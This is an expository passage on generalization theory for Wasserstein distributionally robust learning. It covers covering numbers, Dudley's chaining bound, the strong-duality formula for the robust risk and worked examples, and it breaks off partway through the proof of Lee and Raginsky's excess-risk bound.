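# Covering-number generalization bounds for Wasserstein distributionally robust learning

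## Pointwise attacks, Wasserstein balls and covering numbers

Distributionally robust learning trains a model against the worst data distribution in some set around the observed data. In the Wasserstein version, that set is a ball containing every distribution that can be reached by moving the data's probability mass, as long as the total movement stays within a fixed limit. Adversarial training, the better-known alternative, lets an imagined attacker shift every training input by a small amount and fits the model to the shifted inputs.

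Either method can produce a model whose worst-case loss is low on the training sample but much higher on new data. *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett, 2018) describes an image classifier that reaches about 96% accuracy on attacked training images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, but only 47% on attacked test images. A generalization bound limits such gaps in terms of the sample size and the richness of the model class. The main bound for Wasserstein robust learning measures richness by covering numbers and relies on a fair amount of statistical learning theory.

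### Samples, risks and gaps

An example is a pair $z=(x,y)$ of an input and a label. A hypothesis $h$ is a candidate predictor, and $f(z)$ is its loss on $z$. For quadratic loss, $f(z)=(y-h(x))^2$. The class $F$ is the set of these loss functions, one for each hypothesis. Every loss lies between 0 and a constant $M$.

The learner holds $n$ independent examples $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ from an unknown distribution $P$. The empirical distribution $P_n$ puts weight $1/n$ on each of them. The risk of $f$ on $P$ and its risk on the sample are

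$$R(P,f)=\mathbf{E}_P[f(Z)],\qquad R(P_n,f)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(Z_i).$$

The generalization gap of $f$ is $R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)$, which compares one hypothesis on two distributions. The excess risk compares two hypotheses on one distribution: it is $R(P,\hat f)$ for the learned $\hat f$, minus the smallest risk on $P$ that any member of $F$ attains. A bound on the gap leads to a bound on the excess risk. Suppose $\hat f$ minimizes the sample risk and $f^*$ minimizes the risk on $P$. Then

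$$R(P,\hat f)-R(P,f^*)\le \big[R(P,\hat f)-R(P_n,\hat f)\big]+\big[R(P_n,f^*)-R(P,f^*)\big],$$

because $\hat f$ does at least as well as $f^*$ on the sample. The second bracket concerns a single fixed function and shrinks by the law of large numbers. The first is harder, since $\hat f$ depends on the same sample that measures its risk. The usual way out is to bound the gap for all of $F$ at once. The same decomposition works when a robust risk replaces the ordinary one.

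### Two models of the adversary

In a pointwise attack the adversary sees the trained model and moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$ in some norm, leaving the label alone. For the $\ell_r$ norm, $\|v\|_r=(\sum_j|v_j|^r)^{1/r}$, the pointwise adversarial risk is

$$R^{\mathrm{pt}}_{\varepsilon,r}(P,f)=\mathbf{E}_P\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_r\le\varepsilon} f(x',y)\Big].$$

With $r=2$, the limit applies to Euclidean distance. With $r=\infty$, the case that Yin and colleagues study, it applies to the largest change in any one coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel. Adversarial training minimizes the same quantity with $P_n$ in place of $P$.

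The Wasserstein model needs a way to compare whole distributions. A coupling of $P$ and $Q$ is a joint distribution of two examples $(Z,Z')$ in which $Z$ has distribution $P$ and $Z'$ has distribution $Q$. One can read it as a transport plan: given $Z=z$, the distribution of $Z'$ tells where the mass at $z$ goes. The mass at one point may go to several places, a freedom that *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) traces to Kantorovich's version of the transport problem. If $d(z,z')$ is a distance between examples, the Wasserstein distance of order $p\ge1$ is

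$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\text{couplings}}\mathbf{E}\big[d(Z,Z')^p\big]\Big)^{1/p}.$$

As an example on the number line, let $P$ have half its mass at 0 and half at 10, and let $Q$ have a quarter at 0, a quarter at 2 and half at 10. One coupling draws $Z$ and $Z'$ independently, which gives a mean distance of 5. The optimal coupling moves half of the mass at 0 to the point 2 and leaves the rest in place. A quarter of the total mass then travels a distance of 2, so $W_1(P,Q)=0.5$. Higher orders give more weight to long moves, and here $W_2(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac14\cdot 4}=1$.

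The Wasserstein ball of radius $\rho$ around $P$ consists of all $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\rho$. Lee and Raginsky (2017), in *Minimax statistical learning with Wasserstein distances*, whose bound is the centre of the subject, define the worst-case risk over this ball, and the name used for it below is the Wasserstein robust risk:

$$R_{\rho,p}(P,f)=\sup_{W_p(P,Q)\le\rho}R(Q,f).$$

The pointwise model limits the displacement of every input, whereas the Wasserstein model limits only an average displacement.

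Suppose the sample consists of the two points 0 and 10, and the loss is 1 on the interval from 2 to 8 and 0 elsewhere. A pointwise attack with $\varepsilon=0.5$ cannot reach this interval from either point, so the pointwise adversarial risk on the sample is 0. A Wasserstein adversary with $p=1$ and $\rho=0.5$ can move a quarter of the total mass from 0 to 2, so the robust risk is 0.25. With $p=2$ and the same radius, the adversary can move a mass $m$ from 0 to 2 only if $2^2m\le\rho^2=0.25$, so it can move at most one sixteenth of the total mass and the robust risk is 0.0625. In general, a Wasserstein adversary with radius $\rho$ can move a fraction $(\rho/s)^p$ of the data a distance $s$, for any $s\ge\rho$, whereas a pointwise attack cannot move any point farther than $\varepsilon$.

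Another difference is that the Wasserstein adversary may be able to change labels, because the distance $d$ acts on whole examples, labels included. For binary classification, Lee and Raginsky use a distance that adds 1 whenever the labels differ. *Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) allows infinite transport costs, and an infinite cost on label changes restricts the adversary to changing inputs.

The Wasserstein model is harder to analyze than pointwise attacks because the examples share one transport budget. The pointwise adversarial loss, with the maximum inside the expectation, is a function of a single example, so any theorem about averages of bounded functions applies to it directly. Yin and colleagues obtain their basic gap bound this way. Under a Wasserstein constraint, moving mass far from one example leaves less budget for the others, so the robust risk on the sample is no longer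 an average of separate terms. A dual form replaces the shared budget with a penalty on transport and restores the average. Pointwise attacks are the limiting case $p=\infty$ of the Wasserstein family.

From here on, $p$ is the Wasserstein order, $\rho$ is the Wasserstein radius, $r$ is the norm of a pointwise attack, and $\varepsilon$ is the size of that attack. Notation varies in the literature. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) writes $\ell_p$ for the attack norm, Yin and colleagues use $p$ for the norm of a classifier's weights, and Chu writes $\epsilon$ for the Wasserstein radius.

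### Rademacher complexity and the gap

The standard measure of how far a class can overfit is its ability to match noise. Let $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_n$ be independent random signs, each $+1$ or $-1$ with probability one half. The Rademacher complexity of $F$ is

$$\mathfrak{R}_n(F)=\mathbf{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i f(Z_i)\Big],$$

with the expectation over both the signs and the sample. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the signs average out. A class rich enough to be large wherever the sign is $+1$ and zero wherever it is $-1$, on any sample, has complexity close to $M/2$ at every $n$, and then the sample tells the learner nothing.

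Symmetrization connects this quantity to the gap. Imagine a second sample $Z_1',\dots,Z_n'$ from $P$, the "ghost" sample. The risk $R(P,f)$ is the expected average of $f$ on it, so the expected largest gap is at most the expected supremum of $\frac1n\sum_i(f(Z_i')-f(Z_i))$. Exchanging $Z_i$ with $Z_i'$ does not alter the joint distribution, but it flips the sign of the $i$-th difference. One may therefore insert a random sign before each difference without changing the expectation. Splitting the supremum into a part for each sample gives

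$$\mathbf{E}\Big[\sup_{f\in F}\big(R(P,f)-R(P_n,f)\big)\Big]\le 2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(F).$$

This controls the gap only on average over samples. McDiarmid's inequality turns it into a statement about the sample at hand. It applies to any function of independent variables that cannot change much when one variable changes. Here, replacing one example moves the largest gap by at most $M/n$, and the inequality implies that the largest gap exceeds its mean by more than $Mt/\sqrt n$ with probability at most $e^{-2t^2}$. Hence, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every $f\in F$ satisfies

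$$R(P,f)\le R(P_n,f)+2\,\mathfrak{R}_n(F)+M\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

The last term is small. With $M=1$, ten thousand examples and $\delta=0.05$ it is about 0.012, so almost everything depends on the complexity term.

Sonoda, Mizuno and colleagues (2025), in *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity*, checked this whole argument in Lean 4, a language in which a computer verifies every step of a proof. They work with the absolute value of the gap. They also state explicitly, as textbooks tend not to, that an uncountable class needs some continuity in its parameters for the supremum to be a proper random variable. Yin and colleagues quote a variant that uses the complexity on the observed sample and has a larger confidence term. Their version also multiplies the complexity by an extra factor $M$ (their $B$), which can be removed by dividing the loss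 by $M$ and multiplying back at the end.

### Covering numbers and Dudley's entropy integral

Rademacher complexity depends on the values of $f$ at the sample points and nowhere else. A Wasserstein adversary moves mass to other places. Lee and Raginsky give this as a reason to measure the class in the supremum norm, $\|f-g\|_\infty=\sup_z|f(z)-g(z)|$, which takes in the behaviour of the losses outside the support of the data. The covering number $N(F,u)$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $u$ in this norm whose union contains $F$. For the class of constant functions with values between 0 and 1, one ball of radius 0.1 covers an interval of length 0.2, and so $N(F,0.1)=5$. The logarithm of the covering number is the entropy of the class at scale $u$, and the entropy integral adds up its square root over all scales:

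$$C(F)=\int_0^\infty\sqrt{\log N(F,u)}\,du.$$

Since losses lie between 0 and $M$, a single ball of radius $u$ covers $F$ when $u\ge M/2$, so the integrand is zero for those $u$. Whether the integral is finite depends on how fast $N(F,u)$ grows as $u$ approaches 0.

Dudley's theorem bounds the expected supremum of a random process by such an integral. Its main condition is that the process be sub-Gaussian, which means that differences between nearby members of the process have tails no heavier than those of a normal variable of matching size. For a family of mean-zero variables $Y_f$ the condition reads

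$$\mathbf{E}\,e^{t(Y_f-Y_g)}\le e^{t^2\|f-g\|_\infty^2/2}\quad\text{for all } t \text{ and all } f,g\in F,$$

and the conclusion is $\mathbf{E}\sup_f Y_f\le 12\,C(F)$. The process that matters here is $Y_f=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_i\sigma_i f(z_i)$. It satisfies the condition by Hoeffding's lemma: each signed term $\sigma_i(f(z_i)-g(z_i))/\sqrt n$ contributes at most a factor $e^{t^2\|f-g\|_\infty^2/(2n)}$, and there are $n$ independent terms. Dividing by $\sqrt n$ gives

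$$\mathfrak{R}_n(F)\le\frac{12\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}.$$

The proof uses chaining. If $m$ variables are each sub-Gaussian with parameter $s$, their expected maximum is at most $s\sqrt{2\log m}$. This bound does not apply directly to an infinite class, so chaining approximates each function using a sequence of increasingly fine finite covers.

Start with a radius $u_0$ so large that one ball covers $F$, and halve it repeatedly, $u_k=u_0/2^k$. At each scale choose a smallest cover, and let $\pi_k(f)$ be a centre within $u_k$ of $f$. Then $Y_f$ equals $Y_{\pi_0(f)}$, which is the same variable for all $f$ and has mean zero, plus the steps $Y_{\pi_k(f)}-Y_{\pi_{k-1}(f)}$, plus a remainder that vanishes as the scale shrinks. The two centres in the $k$-th step are at most $u_k+u_{k-1}=3u_k$ apart, and at most $N(F,u_k)^2$ pairs of centres can occur. By the finite maximum, the $k$-th step contributes at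 most

$$3u_k\sqrt{2\log N(F,u_k)^2}=6\,u_k\sqrt{\log N(F,u_k)}.$$

Finer steps have more possibilities but are shorter. We now compare the sum with an integral. On the interval from $u_{k+1}$ to $u_k$, which has length $u_k/2$, the integrand is at least $\sqrt{\log N(F,u_k)}$, because covering $F$ with smaller balls never takes fewer of them. So the $k$-th term is at most 12 times the integral over that interval, which gives the constant 12 in the bound.

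Other versions of the theorem have different constants. Zhang, Lee and Liu (2026), in *AI4SLT*, prove a general version in Lean with $12\sqrt2$, integrating up to the diameter of the class. They also list hypotheses that textbooks often omit, such as continuous sample paths. *Compressive Sensing and Neural Networks from a Statistical Learning Perspective* (2020) uses a form with $4\sqrt2$ and a shorter range of integration. Sonoda and colleagues measure distance only on the sample, which can reduce the covering numbers and never increases them. They also stop the chain at a positive scale $a$, so their bound has an extra term $4a$ and an integral that starts at $a$ instead of 0.

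### A ball of parameters in d dimensions

The simplest useful class is $F=\{f_\theta\}$, with $\theta$ ranging over the Euclidean unit ball in $\mathbb{R}^d$. Suppose the losses are $D$-Lipschitz in $\theta$, meaning $\|f_\theta-f_{\theta'}\|_\infty\le D\|\theta-\theta'\|_2$. Any cover of the parameter ball at scale $u/D$ then gives a cover of $F$ at scale $u$.

Volume settles how many balls the parameters need. Pick as many points in the unit ball as possible with pairwise distances greater than $v$. Balls of radius $v$ around them cover everything, since otherwise there would be room for another point. Balls of radius $v/2$ around the same points are disjoint and fit inside a ball of radius $1+v/2$. Comparing volumes, their number is at most $(1+2/v)^d$, the bound that Zhang and colleagues have also verified in Lean. For $v\le1$ this is at most $(3/v)^d$. With $v=u/D$,

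$$N(F,u)\le\Big(\frac{3D}{u}\Big)^d\quad\text{for } u\le D,$$

and for larger $u$ one ball around $f_0$, the loss at $\theta=0$, is enough. The entropy integral follows by the substitution $w=u/(3D)$, as Lee and Raginsky compute it:

$$C(F)\le\int_0^D\sqrt{d\log\frac{3D}{u}}\,du=3D\sqrt d\int_0^{1/3}\sqrt{\log\frac1w}\,dw\le 1.5\,D\sqrt d.$$

The last integral is about 0.47, so rounding it up to one half loses little. Dudley's bound now gives $\mathfrak{R}_n(F)\le18D\sqrt{d/n}$.

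Lee and Raginsky apply this bound to a single artificial neuron with quadratic loss, $f(z)=(y-s(\theta\cdot x))^2$. With $s=\tanh$, inputs in the unit ball and labels between $-1$ and $1$, their formula for the sensitivity gives $D=4$, and the loss is never more than 4. For $d=10$ and $n=10{,}000$ examples, the bound on the expected gap is $36D\sqrt{d/n}\approx4.6$, which is uninformative because it exceeds the largest possible loss. Reducing the bound to 0.4 takes about 1.3 million examples.

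Much of this comes from the constant 12. A cruder argument, which uses a single cover at scale $u$ instead of chaining, gives $\mathfrak{R}_n(F)\le u+D\sqrt{2\log N(F,u)/n}$. At $u=D/\sqrt n$, the resulting bound on the expected gap of the same neuron is about 0.93. The cruder bound has an extra factor of order $\sqrt{\log n}$, so it eventually exceeds the chaining bound, but with these constants only for $n$ beyond $10^{100}$.

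The choice of norm also loosens the bound. For linear functions $x\mapsto w\cdot x$, with inputs of Euclidean length at most $a$ and weights of length at most $b$, Sonoda and colleagues verify the classical dimension-free bound $\mathfrak{R}_n\le ab/\sqrt n$. With $D=ab$, the covering computation for the same functions gives a bound $18\sqrt d$ times larger.

Chaining gives a faster rate than a single scale for classes too rich to be described by finitely many parameters. If $\log N(F,u)$ grows like $u^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha<2$, the entropy integral $C(F)$ is finite and the bound falls as $n^{-1/2}$, while a single scale gives only $n^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$. For example, bounded functions on an interval with a fixed limit on their slope have $\alpha=1$, so the two rates are $n^{-1/2}$ and $n^{-1/3}$. On a cube in $d$ dimensions, $\alpha=d$, so for $d\ge 2$ $C(F)$ is infinite and any bound in terms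 of it is vacuous. A chain that stops at a positive scale still gives a finite bound, but already at $d=3$ this bound falls more slowly than $n^{-1/2}$.

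## The dual form of the Wasserstein robust risk

The Wasserstein robust risk is a supremum over infinitely many distributions. Duality turns it into a minimum over a single number $\lambda\ge0$. For each $\lambda$, define the penalized loss

$$\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)=\sup_{z'}\big\{f(z')-\lambda\,d(z,z')^p\big\}.$$

This is the largest loss reachable from $z$ after a charge of $\lambda$ per unit of transport cost, where the cost of a move is the $p$-th power of its length. Strong duality says that for every radius $\rho>0$

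$$R_{\rho,p}(P,f)=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\rho^p+\mathbf{E}_P\big[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z)\big]\Big\}.$$

*Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (Gao and Kleywegt, 2016) and *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet and Murthy, 2016) proved the theorem independently and appeared within days of each other. Both assume that $f$ is upper semicontinuous, which means that as $z'$ approaches $z$, the values $f(z')$ may drop below $f(z)$ but may not stay above it by a fixed amount. The same formula holds on the sample, with $P_n$ in place of $P$ and the expectation replaced by an average over the examples.

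### An upper bound from any λ

One half of the theorem follows directly from the definition of a coupling, and the proof here is Blanchet and Murthy's. Take any $Q$ with $W_p(P,Q)\le\rho$, and let $(Z,Z')$ be an optimal coupling of $P$ and $Q$, so that $\mathbf{E}[d(Z,Z')^p]\le\rho^p$. Since $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z)$ is a supremum over all destinations, it is at least as large as the value at the particular destination $Z'$. Therefore

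$$f(Z')\le\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z)+\lambda\,d(Z,Z')^p .$$

Taking expectations on both sides gives

$$R(Q,f)\le\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z)]+\lambda\,\mathbf{E}[d(Z,Z')^p]\le\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_{\lambda,f}(Z)]+\lambda\rho^p .$$

The right side does not depend on $Q$, so for every $\lambda\ge0$ it is an upper bound on the supremum over the ball, which is the robust risk. The infimum of the right side over $\lambda\ge0$ is therefore also an upper bound. This argument does not use the continuity of $f$.

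### Why the bound is tight

*A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Yang and Gao, 2022) gives the shortest proof of the reverse inequality. It treats the robust risk as a function $V(b)$ of the budget $b=\rho^p$. This function is nondecreasing and concave. To see that it is concave, suppose one transport plan has cost $b_0$ and risk $r_0$, and another has cost $b_1$ and risk $r_1$. Moving a fraction $1-t$ of the mass at every point by the first plan and the remaining fraction $t$ by the second gives a mixed plan with cost $(1-t)b_0+tb_1$ and risk $(1-t)r_0+tr_1$, so the graph of $V$ lies on or above every chord.

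A concave function has a supporting line at each $b>0$, which touches the graph at $b$ and nowhere runs below it. Let $\lambda^*$ be the slope of such a line. It is nonnegative because $V$ never decreases, and

$$V(b')\le V(b)+\lambda^*(b'-b)\quad\text{for all } b'\ge0.$$

Now take any coupling in which $Z$ has distribution $P$, with no limit on its cost, and call that cost $b'$. Its risk is at most $V(b')$, which gives

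$$\mathbf{E}\big[f(Z')-\lambda^*d(Z,Z')^p\big]\le V(b')-\lambda^*b'\le V(b)-\lambda^*b .$$

Because no budget restricts these couplings, they can move the mass at each $z$ to a point $z'$ where $f(z')-\lambda^*d(z,z')^p$ is arbitrarily close to its supremum. This brings the left side as close as desired to $\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_{\lambda^*,f}(Z)]$. Hence $\lambda^*b+\mathbf{E}_P[\varphi_{\lambda^*,f}(Z)]\le V(b)$, which together with the upper bound proves equality and shows that $\lambda^*$ attains the minimum. Zhang, Yang and Gao phrase the argument as a Legendre transform applied twice. The transform of a concave function gives the intercept of the supporting line for each slope, and a second transform recovers the function from those intercepts.

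The delicate step is choosing a best destination for every $z$ at once. A finite sample requires only $n$ choices, so this poses no difficulty. For a general $P$, the choice must depend measurably on $z$, since otherwise it does not define a coupling. Zhang, Yang and Gao show that the dual formula holds at all positive budgets exactly when the supremum and the expectation can be exchanged in this way, and that every complete separable metric space permits the exchange. Their theorem also allows infinite transport costs, so it covers an adversary who cannot change labels.

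Upper semicontinuity is therefore a stronger assumption than the formula needs when $\rho>0$. Gao and Kleywegt dropped it from the version they published in 2023, which *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) restates with only a growth condition on the loss. Without upper semicontinuity, the formula can fail at $\rho=0$. Let $P$ put all its mass at 0 on the real line, and let the loss be 0 at 0 and 1 everywhere else. At $\rho=0$ the adversary cannot move any mass, so the robust risk is 0. At any positive radius, the adversary can move all the mass slightly and raise the risk to 1. The dual formula gives 1 even at $\rho=0$, because $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(0)=1$ for every $\lambda$.

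The growth condition is necessary. If the loss grows faster than any constant multiple of $d^p$, moving a vanishing amount of mass farther and farther away makes the risk arbitrarily large. For example, take $f(z)=z^2$ on the real line and $p=1$. Moving mass $\rho/s$ from 0 to $s$ stays within the budget and adds $\rho s$ to the risk, which grows without bound as $s$ increases. Losses between 0 and $M$ always satisfy the condition.

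Blanchet and Murthy prove the theorem by approximating the example space with a growing sequence of compact sets, and they allow transport costs that are not powers of a distance. They also remark that Gao and Kleywegt's original proof appears to assume that closed balls are compact. This assumption fails in infinite-dimensional spaces such as spaces of random paths, which are Blanchet and Murthy's main concern, but the objection does not apply when the examples are finite-dimensional vectors.

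### λ as a price, and the worst distribution

The slope $\lambda^*$ is the penalty per unit of transport cost at which the adversary's optimal moves use exactly the budget $\rho^p$. If the budget grows by a small amount, the robust risk grows by about $\lambda^*$ times that amount. For a given $\lambda$, $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)$ is the largest loss the adversary can reach by moving $z$, after subtracting the transport penalty. It is never below $f(z)$, because leaving $z$ in place incurs no penalty, and it falls as $\lambda$ rises. Unlike a pointwise attack, which limits how far each point can move, the penalized loss allows a move of any length that raises the loss by more than the penalty. Fixing $\lambda$ during training, instead of minimizing over it, gives a different objective with its own bounds.

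Blanchet and Murthy give conditions that identify a worst-case distribution. Mass at $z$ moves only to points that attain the supremum in $\varphi_{\lambda^*,f}(z)$, and if $\lambda^*>0$, the transport uses the whole budget. If $\lambda^*=0$, the budget is large enough to move all the mass to points where the loss is largest, so a larger budget would not increase the risk.

Gao and Kleywegt's proof builds such a distribution. As $\lambda$ increases, $\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)$ falls at a rate equal to the transport cost from $z$ to its best destination. The slope of the dual objective is therefore $\rho^p$ minus the mean of these costs. This slope changes sign at a positive minimizer, so when destinations tie, choosing those with the lowest cost gives a mean of at most $\rho^p$, and choosing those with the highest cost gives a mean of at least $\rho^p$. A mixture of the two choices has mean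 cost exactly $\rho^p$, and its risk equals the dual value.

For a sample of $n$ points, Gao and Kleywegt show that whenever a worst-case distribution exists, there is one supported on at most $n+1$ points. In this distribution, at most one training example is split between two destinations, and every other example moves as a whole or stays in place. One split is enough because, once the candidate destinations are known, dividing the mass among them is a linear program with a single budget constraint.

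How far the mass travels depends on the shape of the loss. Take $f(z)=z^2$ on the line with $p=2$, a case in which every point moves a little. *Distributionally Robust PCA with Data-Adaptive Wasserstein Geometry* calculates the penalized loss for quadratic functions of this kind, and in one dimension the formula in that 2026 paper reduces to

$$\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)=\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}z^2\quad\text{for }\lambda>1,$$

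with an infinite value at lower prices (for $z\ne0$). If the data have root mean square $q$, minimizing the dual gives $\lambda^*=1+q/\rho$ and a robust risk of $(q+\rho)^2$. The worst distribution multiplies every data point by $1+\rho/q$. With $q=1$ and $\rho=0.1$, all the data stretch by 10%, the price is 11 and the risk rises from 1 to 1.21.

A loss that is flat and then jumps has the opposite effect. Let $f$ be $\alpha$ on a closed set $A$ and 0 elsewhere, and write $d(z,A)$ for the distance from $z$ to the nearest point of $A$. Then

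$$\varphi_{\lambda,f}(z)=\max\{0,\;\alpha-\lambda\,d(z,A)^p\}.$$

For a dual variable $\lambda$, the adversary gains from moving a point into $A$ only if the transport cost is less than $\alpha/\lambda$. It moves the points nearest to $A$ first until the budget runs out, usually partway through one point's mass, and leaves the remaining mass where it is.

A worst distribution need not exist. In one of Gao and Kleywegt's examples, the Wasserstein ball is centered at a point mass at 0 on the half-line $[0,\infty)$, the loss is $\max(0,z-a)$ for some $a>0$, and $p=1$. Moving mass $\eta$ from 0 to $\rho/\eta$ gives a risk of $\rho-\eta a$ for small $\eta$. This risk approaches $\rho$ as $\eta$ shrinks, but no distribution in the ball attains it. On a closed and bounded region of $\mathbb{R}^d$, mass cannot move arbitrarily far, and an upper semicontinuous loss always has a worst distribution.

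### Two hypotheses

Lee and Raginsky use a class of only two loss functions to show how the robust risk changes what a learner selects. Examples are numbers between 0 and 2, and $P$ is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The first hypothesis always loses 1, so $f_0(z)=1$. The second has

$$f_1(z)=\begin{cases}0,& z<1,\\ \alpha,& z\ge1,\end{cases}$$

with a large $\alpha$, here 100. Training data from $P$ practically never reach $z=1$, so on any sample $f_1$ has risk 0 and $f_0$ has risk 1. Ordinary risk minimization always selects $f_1$, although a small drift of the data past 1 would make it very costly.

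Suppose there are 10 training points, the largest at 0.9 and the next at 0.8, with $p=1$ and $\rho=0.005$. Each point has a tenth of the mass. The shortest move that increases the risk of $f_1$ takes mass from 0.9 to 1, a distance of 0.1. With $\rho=0.005$, we can move a mass of $0.005/0.1=0.05$ that far, which is half the mass at 0.9. The loss is then 100 on this 5% of the data and 0 on the rest, so the robust risk of $f_1$ is at least 5.

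The dual confirms that no other plan does better. At $\lambda=1000$, moving from 0.9 to 1 gains 100 and costs $1000\times0.1=100$, so the penalized loss there is 0. It is also 0 at every other training point, since each lies farther from 1. The dual value is

$$1000\times0.005+0=5,$$

and by the easy inequality the robust risk cannot exceed it. Other prices give weaker bounds. At $\lambda=800$ the budget term is 4, the penalized loss at 0.9 is 20 and its average over the sample is 2, for a total of 6. At $\lambda=1200$ the penalized loss is 0 everywhere and the budget term alone is 6.

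The multiplier of 1000 is also the rate at which the risk increases with the budget $\rho$, so $\rho=0.006$ would give a risk of 6. Once $\rho$ passes 0.01, the adversary has moved all the mass at 0.9 and must start moving the mass at 0.8. That mass has to travel twice as far, so the multiplier drops to 500. This decrease in the multiplier as $\rho$ grows is the concavity used in the proof.

| Criterion on the sample | $f_0$ | $f_1$ | Selected |
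|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary risk | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| Pointwise attack, $\varepsilon=0.005$ | 1 | 0 | $f_1$ |
| Wasserstein, $p=1$, $\rho=0.005$ | 1 | 5 | $f_0$ |

A pointwise attack of size 0.005 moves the largest point only to 0.905 and leaves the risk of $f_1$ at 0. The attack would need $\varepsilon=0.1$ to reach $z=1$, which would raise the risk of $f_1$ to 10. Whether $f_0$ is the better choice depends on how the data change after training. If they never drift, the Wasserstein learner incurs an unnecessary loss of 1 on every example.

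On $P$, a Wasserstein adversary with the same radius moves the mass between 0.9 and 1 up to 1. This shifts the distribution by a Wasserstein distance of $0.1^2/2=0.005$ and gives $f_1$ a robust risk of 10, twice its value on the sample. A multiplier of 1000 minimizes both dual objectives, so the multiplier times the radius is 5 in each case. The penalized loss averages 5 on $P$ and 0 on the sample, which accounts for the whole gap between the two robust risks.

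The robust learner fails when no training point lies close enough to 1. If the budget is too small to move 1% of the mass to $z=1$, the robust risk of $f_1$ on the sample is below 1, so the learner selects $f_1$. With $\rho=0.005$ this happens when the largest training point is less than 0.5. If the largest point is 0.4, for instance, the robust risk of $f_1$ is $100\times0.005/0.6\approx0.83$ on the sample but 10 on $P$. All ten points fall below 0.5 with probability $0.5^{10}$, about one in a thousand.

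Lee and Raginsky's general formula for the failure probability is $(1-\rho\alpha^{1/p})^n$. In this example it is exact for up to 100 points, because one point then has at least the necessary 1% of the mass. For larger samples it understates the failure probability. Failure is much more common with a smaller radius. With $\rho=0.0005$, the learner selects $f_0$ only if some point lies within 0.05 of 1. The probability that no point does is $0.95^{10}$, about 60%, for a sample of ten, and 0.6% for a sample of a hundred. The robust risk of $f_1$ on $P$ at this radius is about 3.2, so $f_0$ still has the lower robust risk.

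Raising $\alpha$ to 500 at the same radius raises that figure to about 15.8 and lowers the failure probability for ten points to about 6%. The Rademacher complexity of the class stays the same, because $f_1$ has not changed on any data drawn from $P$. The supremum distance between $f_0$ and $f_1$, which covering numbers use, rises from 99 to 499.

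## The covering-number bound for a fixed radius, step by step

Robust training at a fixed radius $\rho$ selects the hypothesis $\hat f$ with the smallest Wasserstein robust risk on the sample. Lee and Raginsky bound its excess robust risk, which is the amount by which its robust risk on $P$ exceeds the smallest in the class. Their Theorem 2 states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample,

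$$R_{\rho,p}(P,\hat f)-\inf_{f\in F}R_{\rho,p}(P,f)\le\frac{48\,C(F)}{\sqrt n}+\frac{48\,L\,\mathrm{diam}^p}{\sqrt n\,\rho^{p-1}}+3M\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

In *Universal generalization guarantees for Wasserstein distributionally robust models*, Le and Malick (2024) count this bound among the first "approximate" bounds for Wasserstein robust models, meaning those with error terms that vanish as the sample grows.

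The theorem needs three assumptions. The example space is bounded, and $\mathrm{diam}$ is the largest distance between two examples. The losses are upper semicontinuous and lie between 0 and $M$. Every loss $f$ is also $L$-Lipschitz in the example, so $f(z')-f(z)\le L\,d(z,z')$ for all $z$ and $z'$.

Images satisfy the first assumption, although their diameter can be large. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, and if each runs from 0 to 1, the Euclidean diameter is about 55. The Lipschitz assumption is the most restrictive of the three. On continuous inputs it excludes the plain error count, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the decision boundary. It also excludes the hypothesis $f_1$ of the two-hypothesis example. It allows the hinge loss $\max\{0,1-y\,h(x)\}$, a standard substitute for the error count. Lee and Raginsky show that the hinge loss has Lipschitz constant $\max\{2H,L_0\}$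 if $|h|\le H$, $h$ is $L_0$-Lipschitz, and a label change adds 1 to the distance.

### Two deviations

The proof starts from the decomposition used for ordinary risks. If $f^*$ has the smallest robust risk on $P$, the excess robust risk is at most

$$\big[R_{\rho,p}(P,\hat f)-R_{\rho,p}(P_n,\hat f)\big]+\big[R_{\rho,p}(P_n,f^*)-R_{\rho,p}(P,f^*)\big].$$

Duality turns each bracket into a deviation of penalized losses. Let $\hat\lambda$ minimize the dual objective for $\hat f$ on the sample. The same $\hat\lambda$ may not be optimal on $P$, but every value of the dual variable gives an upper bound there, so

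$$R_{\rho,p}(P,\hat f)\le\hat\lambda\rho^p+\mathbf{E}_P\big[\varphi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}(Z)\big],\qquad R_{\rho,p}(P_n,\hat f)=\hat\lambda\rho^p+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}(Z_i).$$

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels the budget terms and leaves

$$R_{\rho,p}(P,\hat f)-R_{\rho,p}(P_n,\hat f)\le\mathbf{E}_P\big[\varphi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}(Z)\big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\varphi_{\hat\lambda,\hat f}(Z_i).$$

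The same argument bounds the second bracket, with $P$ and $P_n$ exchanged and with $\lambda^*$, the minimizer for $f^*$ on $P$. Each bracket is therefore at most the deviation between the expectation and the sample average of a penalized loss. A penalized loss is at least $f(z)\ge0$ and at most the largest value of $f$, so it also lies between 0 and $M$.

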